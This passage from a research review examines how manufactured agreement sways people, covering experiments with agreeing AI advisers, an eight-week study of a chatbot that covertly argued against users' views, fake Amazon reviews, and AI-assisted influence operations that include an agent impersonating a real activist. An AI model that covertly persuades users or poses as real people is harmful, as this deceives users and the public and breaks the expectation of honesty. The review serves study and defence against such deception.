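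On all three tasks, people switched less often after a vote of four to one than after a vote of three to nothing. They also switched less often after three to two than after two to one. If the advisers are independent, the two votes in each pair are equally strong evidence, because one dissenter cancels one supporter. People seem to have reacted to the presence of disagreement as well as to the balance of opinion, much as Asch's students did. The comparison is rough, since different people saw the two sizes of panel, the cases that split the advisers may have been harder, and models trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes.

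Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people who thought the AIs more intelligent, or felt more pressure from them, switched more often. Only three of the eighteen correlations in the main experiment were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants' comments are more helpful. Some wrote that a repeated majority view "seemed more correct", while others felt they "had to go along".

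The type of question explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Tsuchiya and Baba asked questions with right answers, while Song and colleagues asked about public controversies. Lee and Lee gave the same people both types and found that unanimity made a difference only on factual questions. Song and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. The number of agents affected opinions about whether video games promote violence, which evidence could help to answer, but not about whether to allow self-driving cars, which depends more on what people are willing to permit.

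But agreement may act as pressure on factual questions too. Lee and Lee's participants reported that social pressure had led them to give answers they didn't believe slightly more often on factual statements than on preferences. Both this study and the one by Song and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them, and people may not know. The safest conclusion is that agreement among AIs can work as evidence when a question has a correct answer and people regard the AIs as separate advisers. A building plan raises questions of both fact and preference, since residents may disagree about how much traffic the flats would bring and how much is tolerable.

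### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

All of these experiments paid people to read what the agents wrote. People might never start such a conversation outside a laboratory. To measure how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for several months. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

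The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the finer measure of opinion did detect a small effect.

The covert chatbot brought up the policy in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to encourage it. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the argument, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were shorter, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.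 The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after it, while a covert remark might have been weeks old.

The chatbot invented no peers, so the 1-point figure isn't an estimate of the effect fake neighbours could have, but it is a good reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory than inside it. Unlike the chatbot, the developer's personas wouldn't have to wait for an opening, because a residents' chat about the flats is already on the right subject. But residents can skim or mute a chat, which paid participants can't easily do. Although the chatbot was subtle, its users were slightly more likely than others to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

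### From declared AIs to invented people

Experiments in which participants know the agents are AIs could underestimate the effect of invented people. If participants treat five agents as one source, they are right to give the agreement less weight, but someone who believes four personas are four neighbours has no reason to do this. Participants also had no chance of meeting the agents again, whereas a resident expects to run into the people in the chat.

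The experiments could also overestimate the effect of invented personas. People may defer to an AI on factual questions because they think it knows a lot, and an invented bus driver wouldn't benefit from that. Participants who have been told that the speakers are AI also can't find this out later, whereas a resident who learns that the bus driver is fake may turn against the plan. On matters of local opinion, though, where neighbours are the obvious authorities, the experiments probably underestimate the effect of personas that go undetected, but they give little evidence of how often that would happen.

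A few experiments come closer to the deceptive case. In a second experiment with 88 more participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AI advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. Participants relied on these advisers no more than on plain ones. Human features alone therefore seem to add little, but the participants knew the advice came from AI.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, used deception about people. They gave moral dilemmas to 165 participants in Russia. Some answered on a video call after hearing most of a group of six accomplices, who posed as fellow participants and always agreed with each other. Others heard a supposed AI with a robotic voice, which was really a set of recordings. The single AI had about as much influence as the six people when it gave a sentence or two of reasons, and less when it gave only answers. The accomplices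 outnumbered the AI and gave no reasons, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of believing that a speaker is human. The paper's account of how it scored conformity is also confusing, which is another reason for some caution.

A 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which Velez and colleagues cite, found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the model was human. The study used a single speaker making arguments, so it can't show what happens when several apparent people agree.

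Researchers could settle the question by putting each participant in a chat with either one or four AI-run speakers and keeping the arguments the same. They would tell some participants that the speakers were copies of one AI, others that they were separately built AIs, and others that they were people. They would mainly compare how much difference the three extra speakers make under each description. If the extra speakers matter more when participants think they are human, existing experiments underestimate the danger. Participants should answer both factual questions and questions of preference in the chat, in private, and again some weeks later.

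Part of this design has already worked on a small scale. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) added a bot to live discussions among four or five people, labeling it "Alex" in one condition and "Alex (AI Moderator)" in another. The study examined the range of arguments people raised, not conformity, but the same method would work with four bots that agree.

The full experiment would have to deceive some of its participants, as Asch did. Lee and Lee note that an earlier attempt to test persuasion using undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum was withdrawn after a public backlash. A laboratory version could ask for consent beforehand and explain the deception afterwards, as Venerina and colleagues did. It would also need to ask participants who they thought they had been talking to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy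 of Social Networks* (2025) placed one bot among human peers. In the groups with the bot, 51 percent of people said they had interacted with a bot, as did 22 percent in the groups without one.

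## How fake reviews affect buyers

Fake reviews provide better evidence about real deception than experiments in which people are told the speakers are artificial, because shoppers believe the reviewers are customers and online shops record what sells.

### From reviews to a rating and a ranking

Most review sites display the average of customers' star ratings. Suppose a kettle has 20 genuine reviews averaging 3.5 stars. If its seller adds 10 fake five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.0. Reaching 4.5 would take 40 fake reviews in total, because each one raises the average less than the one before. A kettle with 2,000 genuine reviews averaging 3.5 would need 1,000 fakes to reach 4.0, so ratings are easiest to manipulate when a product has few genuine reviews.

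The rating and the number of reviews probably also affect where a shop places the kettle in its search results. Products near the top get more buyers, some of whom leave reviews, so a few early fake reviews can have effects long after the seller posts them.

Many shops now put an AI-written summary above the reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that these summaries give fake reviews extra weight. Amazon's software picks out the themes that reviews mention most often, then assesses the tone of only the reviews that mention them. Genuine customers write about many different things, such as a lid that sticks, while paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at length. Suppose a kettle has 10 fake reviews and 20 genuine ones, and all of the fakes but only 5 of the genuine reviews mention that it boils quickly. The fakes then make up a third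 of the reviews behind the star average, but two-thirds of those behind the summary's comment on boiling speed.

Zhai and Ching found that products more likely to have fake reviews got more positive review summaries than their star ratings would predict. This pattern did not appear among expensive products, which cost more to manipulate. After Amazon introduced the summaries in 2023, the suspect products gained about 20 percent in sales rank, while products that Amazon sells itself lost about 10 percent. However, the study mostly had to infer which products had fake reviews, and other things may have changed over the same period.

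### Products whose sellers bought reviews

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed sellers buying reviews. Their research assistants monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. A seller typically asked a group member to buy the product, wait ten days and post a five-star review, then refunded the price. The reviewers were real people and Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases, but sellers gave refunds only for five-star reviews, and many reviewers never opened the box. In *Five Stars Only*, Osborne (2026) describes similar markets that still use Facebook to recruit reviewers for Amazon products and Google Maps businesses.

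When a seller began a fake review campaign, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks. Once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell too, and new ratings ended up lower than they had been at the start, though the products kept their better position in the search results for at least two months. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the products' reviews, but the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, and the median campaign lasted six days.

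These figures don't prove that the reviews raised sales, because many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used an unusually large purge of reviews that Amazon carried out in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time, so they gained hardly any reviews from it. They changed their prices and advertising about as much as sellers who recruited at other times, but their products' sales rank number rose by about 45 percent relative to the others (a higher number means fewer sales).

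Seventy-four products is a small group, and the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand for many goods was changing quickly. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, which supports their explanation.

The paper also calculates when a fake review pays for itself. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, giving one away in exchange for a review costs the seller $15 plus about $4.40 in tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission. Each ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 extra sales. At any given price, fake reviews therefore pay off sooner for sellers whose products cost less to make.

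### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested whether fake reviews lead buyers to choose worse products than they otherwise would, which sales figures can't show. In the study, 10,000 British adults chose between five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or vacuum cleaners on an imitation of Amazon. Participants had a reason to choose carefully because some of them won the product they chose. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all the products and classed one in each set as a "Best Buy" and one as a "Don't Buy". Participants did not see these verdicts, and the fake reviews always promoted the "Don't Buy" product.

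| What shoppers saw | Chose "Don't Buy" (percent) | Chose "Best Buy" (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | 10.5 | 28.3 |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3 | 26.7 |
| Inflated rating and fake text | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Inflated rating and careless fake text | 21.5 | 24.0 |
| Inflated rating, fake text and endorsement by the site | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9 | 23.9 |

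Fake stars and fake text together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. The careless fakes worked almost as well as the others, even though some reviewed a face cream and others admitted that the seller had offered money. Frequent Amazon shoppers were more susceptible than people who rarely shopped there, perhaps because they spent less time on the task and relied more on reviews.

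To estimate what these mistakes cost, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what they would pay. On average, these people valued the best vacuum cleaner at £132 and the worst at £36. By this measure, fake star ratings and review text cost each shopper about £7, or 12 percent of spending. The warning, a banner with tips on spotting fakes, reduced this loss by about 44 percent, mainly by leading people to choose a mediocre product instead of the worst one.

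Participants had to choose a product, and they weren't spending their own money. More importantly, every shopper who saw fake reviews saw them on the worst of five products. The 12 cents is therefore an estimate of the loss when a bad product has fake reviews, and the average loss across all online shopping should be much lower.

### Honest sellers and trust in genuine reviews

In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated the wider damage with an economic model of Amazon based on the products in the Facebook groups and their close competitors. They simulated the market with and without fake reviews. The 2024 draft gives the average loss to buyers as 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another. The higher figure is about 1 percent of a typical product's price. Most purchases in the simulation still went to products without fake reviews.

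In the simulation, honest sellers lost a total of about $4.3 million in profit and buyers lost about $1.1 million, while sellers who bought reviews gained about $3.7 million. Updated figures in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* show that sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2 percent more units and honest sellers sold 4.4 percent fewer. Honest sellers also had to cut their prices.

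Part of this loss comes from shoppers' distrust of genuine reviews. In a survey by Gandhi and colleagues, people guessed on average that 31 of every 100 products on Amazon had bought reviews, but they could hardly tell which ones. Suppose a product's reviews suggest that 80 percent of its buyers are satisfied. A shopper thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the seller bought reviews and that, if so, only 50 percent of buyers are satisfied. She should then expect a satisfaction rate of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 percent. If the seller is honest and the true rate is 80 percent, her estimate is nine points too low because other sellers buy reviews.

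When Gandhi and colleagues simulated a market where buyers distrusted reviews but none were fake, honest sellers' profits fell by about 1.7 percent. Buyers were hardly worse off, because sellers who can't rely on their ratings have to compete more on price. In a market with fakes, some distrust also protects buyers. In the shopping experiment, fake reviews cost people who distrusted reviews 8 cents per dollar and people who trusted reviews 13 cents.

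Some of the model's conclusions may depend on its details. The 2024 draft found that Amazon earned slightly more with fake reviews than without them, but the 2025 version by Gandhi and colleagues concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. In both versions, buyers lose and sales move from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

### Good products and newcomers

Few people will buy a good new kettle if it has no reviews, and it can't get reviews until somebody buys it. The seller might get sales started by inventing a few customers, and if the kettle is as good as they say, nobody who buys it will be disappointed.

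The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that fake reviews could even make ratings more informative. This can happen if a slightly higher rating raises sales most for products that are already highly rated. Sellers of the best products then have the strongest reason to buy fake reviews, and doing so widens the gap in ratings between their products and worse ones.

He and colleagues tested these ideas against their Amazon data. Few of the products were new: the median product had been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews, and sellers began recruiting reviewers in the first month for only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products. If good products had needed only an initial push, they should have kept selling and kept their high ratings afterwards. Instead, products with very few reviews got a larger boost in sales than the others, followed by a similar fall. The share of one-star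 reviews also rose after the campaigns ended, especially for the youngest products. Among products whose sellers had started recruiting within 60 days of putting them on sale, more than 20 percent of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaigns ended.

Some of those one-star reviews may have come from buyers who expected an excellent product, got a mediocre one and wanted to correct the rating. Ratings are an imperfect measure of how well buyers did, as He and colleagues accept. But Gandhi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about quality after removing the estimated fakes. They estimated that a genuine reviewer had a 41 percent chance of being fully satisfied with a product that had bought reviews, compared with 64 percent for other products. These are averages, so some good products probably benefited from fake reviews, and perhaps their buyers did too. Still, the evidence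 shows that fake reviews on Amazon mostly promoted worse products.

A newcomer can also get reviews honestly. Amazon runs a scheme in which reviewers get free products, disclose this, and can be as critical as they like. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study of incentivised reviews on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, which found that better sellers tended to join and that the market worked better as a result. This makes sense because a seller has much more reason to pay for candid reviews if it expects them to be positive.

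### How common fake and AI-written reviews are

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes the scale of review fraud as unknown, since fake reviews are designed to go unnoticed. Review sites can count only the fakes they catch. Trustpilot removed about 4.5 million reviews in 2024, or 7 percent of the total, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The share rose to more than 10 percent in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or both.

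Outside estimates vary even more. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) reports a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services that classed more than 10 million, about 14 percent, as fake. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed about 42 percent as "fake or unreliable", a much looser category.

The study of 73 million reviews also found that more than 2 million, or about 3 percent, were partly or entirely AI-generated. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* gives a similar figure, but Pangram sells detection software. Any such count will also miss AI text that the software fails to recognise.

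An AI-written review isn't necessarily fake, because a diner may ask an assistant to tidy up her account of a real meal. But this can still make the review less useful. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) found that Yelp and Amazon reviews with detected AI use were perceived as lower in quality, even when compared with other reviews by the same person.

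*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examines the timing of reviews of more than 72,000 businesses for signs of AI's influence. In the week after AI companies launched new models or cut prices, the share of one-star reviews rose and the share of five-star reviews fell. The paper suggests that some businesses had stopped using AI to praise themselves and started using it to attack competitors. This evidence is indirect because the timing doesn't show who wrote any particular review.

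The explanation is plausible, though, because AI lowers the cost of fake reviews much more on some sites than on others. On Amazon, most of the cost of a verified fake was the product itself, and attacking a rival meant buying the rival's product at full price, so an assistant that writes the text saves the seller little. On a site that accepts reviews without proof of purchase, writing is most of the work, whether the reviews praise the seller's own business or attack someone else's. The main studies of harm use data from 2019 and 2020, before today's chatbots, so they don't show whether AI-written fakes persuade buyers any better.

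## How fake personas, polls and group chats are used

Researchers who study political fakes can often work out who ran a fake crowd and what it posted, but seldom whether it changed anyone's mind. A seller who buys fake reviews can check whether sales rise, but someone who invents supporters for a politician or policy has no comparable measure, and researchers rarely have one either.

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or political outcomes, usually while hiding who is behind it. Some operations mainly spread forged documents or false news, while others invent people who appear to agree.

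### The argument about AI swarms

In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues published a paper on malicious AI swarms in *Science*. Part of their argument rests on the failure of a large 2016 Twitter operation by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of human labour, since staff could write only so many posts and were slow to learn which ones worked.

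A swarm would escape those limits, because one operator could run personas in many communities at once and quickly learn which messages worked. Suppose a campaign wants people to doubt a city's vote count. One persona, a worried mother, could raise the doubt in a parents' group, and another, a retired engineer, could raise it among model railway enthusiasts. Each would write the way the group's members do, and other personas would like their posts. Anyone who belonged to both groups would think that people with nothing else in common had noticed the same problem. Schroeder and colleagues expect this kind of synthetic consensus to sway people more than evidence does, and they expect those people to repeat the claim.

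Most of the abilities in this account already exist separately. The doubtful claim is that a swarm would succeed where the Russian operation of 2016 failed. If that operation failed because its posts were too few and too clumsy, large numbers of fluent personas would make a big difference. But if it failed because hardly anyone outside a small group pays attention to strangers' political posts, a thousand times as many posts might just reach the same one percent. The paper doesn't settle this, and its predictions depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. It also notes that the Russians wanted to spread distrust as well as change opinions, so the operation may not have failed entirely.

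*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper with the same lead author, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes these swarms from people who use AI to write content and from people who manage a network of synthetic personas. It predicts that hybrid operations will come first, with humans supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and help keeping personas consistent. In one state-backed campaign the paper cites, the operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The cases AI companies have published so far fit the prediction about hybrid operations well.

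### Invented commenters

Much of the public evidence about AI-written personas comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can see an operation while its operators are still planning and writing, but can't track the text once it leaves Claude, Anthropic's assistant. To estimate reach, Anthropic and OpenAI look for the posts online and rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to 6. The scale measures how far material spreads, but not whether anyone believed it.

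OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes how Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics and then write replies, typically of up to ten words. Most of the replies praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos from five channels that the operation also ran. On Facebook, they appeared under reports by mainstream news outlets. The aim there was to flood the comment sections, presumably to make it look as if ordinary Filipinos sided with the president.

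The operation posted thousands of comments. Of those OpenAI found, most had no replies, likes or shares, and none had as many as ten. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the campaign, probably for its current client and future ones. This may help explain why such operations continue even when the public ignores them. A marketing firm can deliver thousands of comments whether or not anyone reads them, and the client may not know whether anyone did.

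Anthropic found a similar but smaller operation in Kenya. One person had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same method to promote retail brands. Because the operator had chosen the political messages before using Claude, Anthropic concluded that the model mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity. The posts stayed within a ring of fake accounts and local influencers.

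Fake accounts can suggest support without posting anything. Anthropic linked a network of about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the network. Users could set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The network's dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

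According to Anthropic, the French advertising agency LKM Company ran about 70 invented news sites, gave each a matching X account, and used more than 250 other accounts to pose as readers and comment. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took whichever side the customer was paying for. They once ran almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the content Anthropic identified drew little response from real people.

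OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. "Tech and Tariffs" used X accounts to attack American tariffs and technology policy. One user involved in the campaign called these accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with criticism. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre posts spread meaningfully beyond the operation, and most of the tariff posts it identified got little or no engagement.

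OpenAI relies on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees opposition to them. Accounts connected to the tariff campaign had also attacked the company directly, falsely claiming that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. But OpenAI calls the debate over data centres legitimate and doesn't blame China for starting it. A claim that China started it would have been hard to believe, because voters chose to limit data centres in almost all of that November's local ballots. At least in those places, the fake American personas agreed with most voters.

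Fake supporters can harm even a popular cause. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can discredit real users by falsely calling them bots, and the accusation is easier to believe when some of the cause's other supporters are fake.

In the case in Anthropic's report that comes closest to a swarm, Iranian exiles linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, shared an AI agent with long-term memory. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. They also created animated avatars that looked like average Iranians to promote the plan of one of the group's leaders. Like a member of a swarm, the agent had a persistent identity and could respond to what people said. But a human committee approved the work and managers reviewed it, so the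 operation was still a hybrid.

### False journalists and a false research centre

Operators have reached more people when they got their material into someone else's publication. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines" and a Russian one called "Dark Clark".

The Iranian operators pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

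The Russian operators ran a supposedly independent research centre in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Its local employees seem to have believed they were doing honest research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one success the operators claimed. They said that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. But OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, so AI's part in the campaign itself was limited.

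The ratings below come from OpenAI and Anthropic. They include one for a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station. OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon."

| Operation | Impression it tried to create | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Ordinary Kenyans admire a minister | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs | Ordinary X users object to American policy | 1 |
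| High Five | Ordinary Filipinos support the president | 2 |
| Malaysian network | Politicians' posts are popular | 2 |
| French agency's sites | Independent newsrooms and readers share a view | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Ordinary users share the operators' views | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Independent journalists share the operators' views | 4 |
| Central African radio scripts | A national station came to its own pro-Russian view | 4 |
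| Dark Clark | Independent researchers and leaked documents discredit Ukraine | 5 |

The two ratings for "Bogus Bylines" make the best comparison because the same people promoted their views by two methods. The pattern also appears across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, where those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the same result for the campaigns that the Russian and Iranian accounts mentioned.

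An established outlet already has an audience, while a new account has to find one. Unlike a crowd of commenters, an article relies on the credibility of a journalist or publication, so readers don't have to think that many people like them agree with it. The operations that spread furthest therefore relied relatively little on simulated social proof, and fake peers look like the weaker tool for reaching a large public.

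### Invented polls

Someone who fakes a poll can claim the support of hundreds of peers without naming any of them. In the summer of 2026, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies released surveys of two American elections. One showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin. The other, in Los Angeles, showed Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, and Bass cited it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum".

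The firm had made up both results. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* reports that the firm confessed in August and called the operation a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, said he was behind it. Bass deleted her post after the poll was exposed.

Axios discusses the polls as part of a wave of AI-enabled fakery but doesn't report that Prakash used AI to make them. AI would hardly have been necessary, since a fake poll needs only a few plausible percentages and a name for the polling firm. The operator doesn't have to keep any biographies consistent, and nobody can ask the respondents where they work.

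Readers also have good reason to trust a poll more than a page of comments, because pollsters try to choose people who represent all voters. If a well-run poll of 600 people shows a 23-point lead, that figure is usually within about 7 points of the true margin. Crowley won by half a point, so Median's figure was off by more than 23 points.

We can't tell from the result whether the poll changed any votes. Many people already saw Hong as the favourite, and the poll strengthened that belief. It may have won her some supporters and persuaded others that they didn't need to vote. The effect in Los Angeles is easier to see, because a sitting mayor shared the false claim with her followers.

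### Group chats and investment fraud

Investment experts have an interest in saying their scheme works. The invented small investors in the WhatsApp groups that Check Point investigated seemed to have no such interest, so a newcomer who wondered whether anyone had really made money had more reason to believe them.

Many scams don't use invented fellow investors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in or around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate their messages. These included investment experts, romantic partners and police officers, so the scams relied mainly on authority, affection and fear. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its members wrote about victims who lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. Some of the people sending the messages may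 have been victims themselves, because the network's conversations also referred to workers' debts, apparent detention and attempts to escape.

The chance of gaining thousands of dollars helps explain why a fraudster might spend weeks on a single group chat. Spending that long to win over one voter gains only one vote. AI makes long conversations much cheaper, so the same method could become worthwhile for smaller rewards. It could already be worthwhile in local politics, where a few dozen people may decide whether a street opposes a building.

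Faking agreement also takes far fewer invented people in a small group chat than in a public comment section. The developer's four invented residents make up 40 percent of a chat with six real participants. To reach the same share of comments on a plan with 3,000 real objections, as in Cardiff, the developer would need 2,000 invented supporters. People in a small chat are more likely to read every message and notice who hasn't replied, while most readers of a long comment section see only a few comments and expect nothing from the people who wrote them.

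Public comments are riskier for the operator because many people can examine the account, as they did with Tomos Owen's in Cardiff. The organiser of an investment chat, by contrast, can choose who joins and remove anyone who asks awkward questions. If every other member is invented, the one real member has nobody in the group to consult.

A residents' chat falls in between. Its members can talk to each other on the street, and eventually somebody will ask whether anyone has met the new nurse. An operator who wants to influence an existing group also has to join it first.

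At least one company seems to have offered fake accounts as a service. Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for a firm called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The user had also created more than 255 fake social media accounts. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a company brochure that offered fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic caught the newer project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. The main purpose was surveillance, but accounts that infiltrate a group can also post in it.

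### Whether these operations reach anyone

Most of the content from these fake crowds drew little or no authentic engagement, even though Anthropic chose the cases because they were among the most notable it had found. A sceptic could fairly say that marketing firms use invented commenters mainly to take money from politicians.

There is also some selection in the other direction. Anthropic often catches operations while their organisers are still preparing them, before they find an audience, and threat reports can't include operations that nobody detects.

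Low engagement is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because likes, replies and shares measure what people do after seeing a post, and social proof can work on people who see it and do nothing. OpenAI studied STORM-2035, a network whose accounts posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military strength. Its posts typically received 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Some people may have read these posts without reacting, but we can't tell how many of the views came from real people or how often the same person was counted twice. Operators can also fake views, as they did in Malaysia.

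Suppose a Filipino voter scrolls past twenty comments praising the president. Her opinion of him stays the same, but she now thinks most people support him. If she dislikes him, she may decide to keep quiet about it. Engagement figures would not show this change in her perceived norm, because she didn't like or answer any of the comments. The experiments with Saudi men and with forged votes suggest that such a change could affect what people do.

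Some fakes are aimed at only a few people. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy. A handful of messages could look like real demand to the person who received them. In another operation, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver to diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses.

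Fake enthusiasm is sometimes aimed first at a platform's recommendation algorithm. Axios cites a report that marketers pay networks of accounts to create false excitement about songs and films. If the algorithm then recommends a song more widely, the song gets real attention.

Even so, the objection is partly right. Platforms often show popular comments first, so few people may scroll far enough to see a comment with no likes. On TikTok, most of High Five's comments were under videos from the operation's own channels. A comment that nobody sees can't change anyone's idea of what their peers think, and for most of these operations there is no good estimate of how many real people they reached.

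*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who co-wrote a recent study that measured changes in what people talked about. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread false stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife had bought luxuries. Each story involved a word that people had hardly ever used in posts about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count the posts that contained both his name and the new word before and after the story appeared. Across 11 stories, the planted story made up an average of about 8 percent of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the following week.

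Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing people's minds, partly because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* raises a similar concern about journalists and election monitors who use social media to gauge what a country thinks. But a count of words may include posts by people who were mocking or correcting the story. Storm-1516 also relied mainly on influencers to spread its stories, so the 8 percent figure doesn't measure what a crowd of invented citizens could achieve.

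DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion. To measure the effect of fake crowds, researchers would need to know which real people saw the posts and what those people thought their peers believed before and after seeing them. They would also need a similar group of people who didn't see the posts. AI companies can't supply this data because they can't track text after it leaves their products. Social media platforms have better records of who saw what. X, which recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, could in principle help researchers survey people who had seen the network's posts. None of the threat reports described here includes such a survey.

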